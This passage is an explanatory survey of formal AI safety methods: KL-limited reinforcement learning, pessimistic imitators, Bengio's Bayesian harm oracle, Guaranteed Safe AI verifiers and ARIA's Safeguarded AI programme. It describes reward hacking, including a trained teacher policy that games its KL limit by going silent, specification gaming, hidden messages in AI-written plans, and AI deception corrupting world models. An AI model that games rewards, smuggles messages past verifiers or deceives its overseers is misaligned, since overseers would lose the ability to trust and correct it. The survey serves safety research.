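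If the agent considers every computable world, the assumption that the real world is among them is mild. But nobody can carry out the two searches over so many worlds, and Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only when the class of models is very simple. A designer who shrinks the class to make the searches possible must reconsider whether it contains the real world.

### Why a KL limit may not be enough

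Language-model developers similarly use the KL penalty to keep a model near behaviour they trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the reference policy is an imitator, which only predicts what trusted people would do. Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because it cannot rule it out. A policy that matches the imitator, taking the action 0.1% of the time, has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

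Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable theory of how people act, and more to those with shorter programs. After an event with no precedent in its data, the imitator still gives some weight to theories in which people suddenly switch to a simple behaviour. Suppose the rule "after this event, maximise the reward" adds 300 bits to the program. The imitator then gives the switch a weight of about 2⁻³⁰⁰, and a policy that makes the switch has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 208 nats over the rest of the agent's life. Over a million actions, that averages 0.0002 nats per action.

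More training data hardly helps, because as data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

To test whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in conversations of 256 tokens. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the reference policy. The teacher was rewarded for the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by another model, and its total KL divergence was limited to 10 or 20. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The first few silences accounted for most of the allowed KL divergence, because after them Mixtral itself predicted more silence.

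GPT-3.5 rated the untrained teacher better than the policy in 88.7% of comparisons when the policy's total KL divergence was limited to 20, and in 84.7% when it was limited to 10. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the share of empty messages stayed the same or rose, even though the KL divergence per token was lower.

The evidence is suggestive but comes from only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The runs also did not test one step of the theory, that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple because they maximise reward.

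Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible theory of the demonstrator assigns to it. When these minimums add up to less than 100%, the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. PEPO, the method for learning from preferences, takes the minimum across its models in much the same way but then rescales the results to 100%. In the example given for PEPO, the minimums add up to 70%, so the pessimistic imitator would ask for help 30% of the time.

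If the true theory is among those considered, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator. Requests for help also become rarer, because the sum of their cubed probabilities over all time is finite. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

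Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. An ensemble of networks is the obvious heuristic substitute, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant theory. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the members of the reward-model ensembles they tested shared the same errors, which supports that caution.

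### A committee of theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action before the agent takes it, instead of redesigning the agent. The check estimates an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A vote may overrule that member. Following whichever member predicts the most harm is safe, but a single crank could then block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore multiply each theory's plausibility by the harm it predicts, pick the theory with the highest product, and use that theory's prediction as the limit. The numbers in this table are made up:

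| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| B | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| C | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

Theory C has the highest product, so the limit is 90%, although the average prediction is only 7.7%.

The proof relies on the true theory becoming the most plausible one after enough independent observations. The selected theory is then no more plausible than the true one, but its product of plausibility and predicted harm is at least as high, so it must predict at least as much harm.

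Before that point, the limit can be wrong. If new data lower C's plausibility to 1% and raise A's to 74%, theory B has the highest product and the limit falls to 10%, but the real risk is 90% if C is true. The theorem guarantees that such errors eventually stop, but not when. Bengio and colleagues also derive limits for observations that are not independent, and note a general trade-off between how tight a limit is and how likely it is to hold.

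This method only judges actions that another system proposes, so it doesn't need to search for the best policy. It does need to search for the worst plausible theory, which requires good estimates of how plausible each theory is. The true theory must also have some weight from the start. Otherwise, the weight moves to the theories closest to it overall, which could still be wrong about a rare disaster.

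Developers do not have to write down a definition of harm, but they need data that contain information about it. Bengio and colleagues leave collecting such data to future work. They also mention that an agent might reach situations in which harm occurs but the records do not show it.

Bengio's Montreal non-profit, LawZero, is developing a system called Scientist AI along these lines. An overview by Damiano Fornasiere, Oliver Richardson and colleagues, published by LawZero, explains how a system can understand the world without having preferences about how it turns out. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero wants to provide guardrails that keep AI from going rogue. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero is therefore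 still building the system's components. The theorem would not apply to a trained network that only approximates the plausibility of theories.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

The other family takes its name from Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that developers of sufficiently capable AI should have to demonstrate its safety, as builders of other critical systems do. Their design has three components:

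- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a statement of what must not happen, or of how probable it may be.
- **Verifier:** a program that checks whether an output or a policy meets the specification in the world model.

An AI system that schedules power stations, for instance, might propose a plan for the next hour. The world model would give ranges for demand and for how much the power lines heat up. The specification might allow at most a 1% chance that any line overheats. The verifier would approve the plan only with a proof that it stays within that limit. The AI system that wrote the plan does not itself have to be proved safe, just as the pilot or neural network does not in run-time assurance.

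Even a harmless-looking plan might carry a hidden message. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by one of the proposal's co-authors, suggests also requiring a proof that the plan is the only acceptable one. The AI system could then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. If 1,024 plans were acceptable, the choice among them could carry ten bits.

### How rough a model can be

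Critics have focused on the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs are about symbols and not the physical world, where the danger lies. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate to about 40%.

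The essay answers that a model can be vague and still be correct. If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and it does, any proof that relies on that prediction holds. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation. It is a large uncertainty set, which makes any method that relies on it conservative.

DNA synthesis is a useful test case for this answer. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. The essay proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. That requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane for each pair of proteins. The essay accepts that this check would also block some useful gene therapies.

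The narrower check makes the problem much smaller, but it still requires reliable predictions of how proteins interact. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals need quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. The check also defines harm as entry into a cell, so it would miss another route Dickson mentions, in which somebody inserts a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

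Dickson also assumes that the proponents promise a failure rate of zero. Martínez Suñé, who later became the science and technology lead of a British programme in this field, replied that the specification can contain probabilities, so the aim is to quantify the risk. A proven limit of 1% would still be much stronger than an ordinary estimate of 1%, if the model is sound. But a model can easily leave something out, as shown by the F-16 that slightly exceeded its g-limit in the tests by Singletary and colleagues.

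The proponents would add a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a backup controller if they disagree. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and a monitor is one of the few ways to test that during use. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* overlooked this condition in objecting that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The stronger objection is that a monitor helps only if the error shows up while the backup can still recover. A power grid, for example, can fall back on a cautious schedule, but no backup can recall a virus after its release.

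The essay limits the proposal to fields with solid science where chaotic effects don't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. It considers chatbots unsuitable because language is too open for a formal definition of safety. Yet it also says the approach is meant for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The essay's restrictions imply that AI systems with this potential should work only on tasks whose outputs a verifier can check, which rules out much of what people now use AI for.

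A proof may also not describe the system that is actually running. Dickson notes that a customer can't tell whether a chatbot's proof matches the system at the other end of the connection. The essay suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. In May 2026, proponents still listed matching proofs to running systems as an open problem.

### What ARIA changed

The largest test of the approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced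 that nine teams would develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees.

Seven months later, David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI for the gatekeeper, and ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it to mathematical tools. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought such models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway.

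ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally dangerous system without one. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis of May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

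By late 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, for purposes ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Some of the theory projects had ended and others were still active, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The theory projects are meant to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Among the physical applications, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes. The programme's work so far consists of foundations and early applications, and it has a year left to produce more.

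The world model is much easier to write for software. A program runs on a processor that people designed and documented, so engineers can describe its behaviour far more exactly than that of a virus or a crowd. Some gaps remain, such as hardware faults and attacks outside the stated model, but they are narrower.

### What cheap proof changes

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson discusses it in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2024, Dickson conceded that AI would probably help with proving, but argued that modelling and specification were harder. The conjecture already had an exact statement, but nobody has one for "this system will not harm people".

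Making proofs easier matters most where engineers can already state exactly what they want to prove, but proving it takes too much work. The American defence research agency DARPA showed in its HACMS programme that verified software can withstand sustained attack, even on a helicopter with people aboard. But as Ammann notes, the effort of proving grew too fast as systems got larger. AI could remove that obstacle.

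AI can also look for certificates, mathematical objects such as barrier functions that are hard to find but easy to check. If a small, trusted program confirms that a certificate is valid, nobody has to trust the AI system that found it. The certificate also removes the need to search for the worst case, because it covers every case in the model.

Dalrymple expects developers to use proof checkers in training as well, since a proof must cover all cases and is therefore harder to fake than a set of passed tests. A model could still exploit a bad specification. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that it return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Any programmer can spot this omission, but people may notice a similar one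 in the specification for a hospital or a power grid only after an accident.

Proof also can't replace missing data. AI might find sharper theorems for pessimistic offline learning, but it can't overturn the proof by Foster and colleagues that some problems need an impractical amount of data. New proofs would also do little for Cohen and Hutter's agent, which already has its theorem but can't feasibly be computed.

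AI can help write world models by proposing equations or finding cases that a draft gets wrong. But the co-author's essay advises against fully automating the work, because an AI system's mistakes, or deliberate deception, could then enter the model that every proof depends on. Ammann writes that as proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit. In the earlier braking example, a computer could check the barrier function instantly, and the car would still hit the wall on a wet road because the designer assumed dry-road braking.

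Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. He thinks it would be uncompetitive to build only verified tools and no generally capable AI. ARIA's new direction largely avoids that dispute, because verified software is useful whatever kind of AI people build.

ARIA also tests some of the assumptions that the proofs rely on. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice with an October 2026 deadline, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for cybersecurity products. AI will verify the products, and a separate team will attack them with AI tools. If the attackers break into a product whose proof is correct, the fault must be in the model or the specification.
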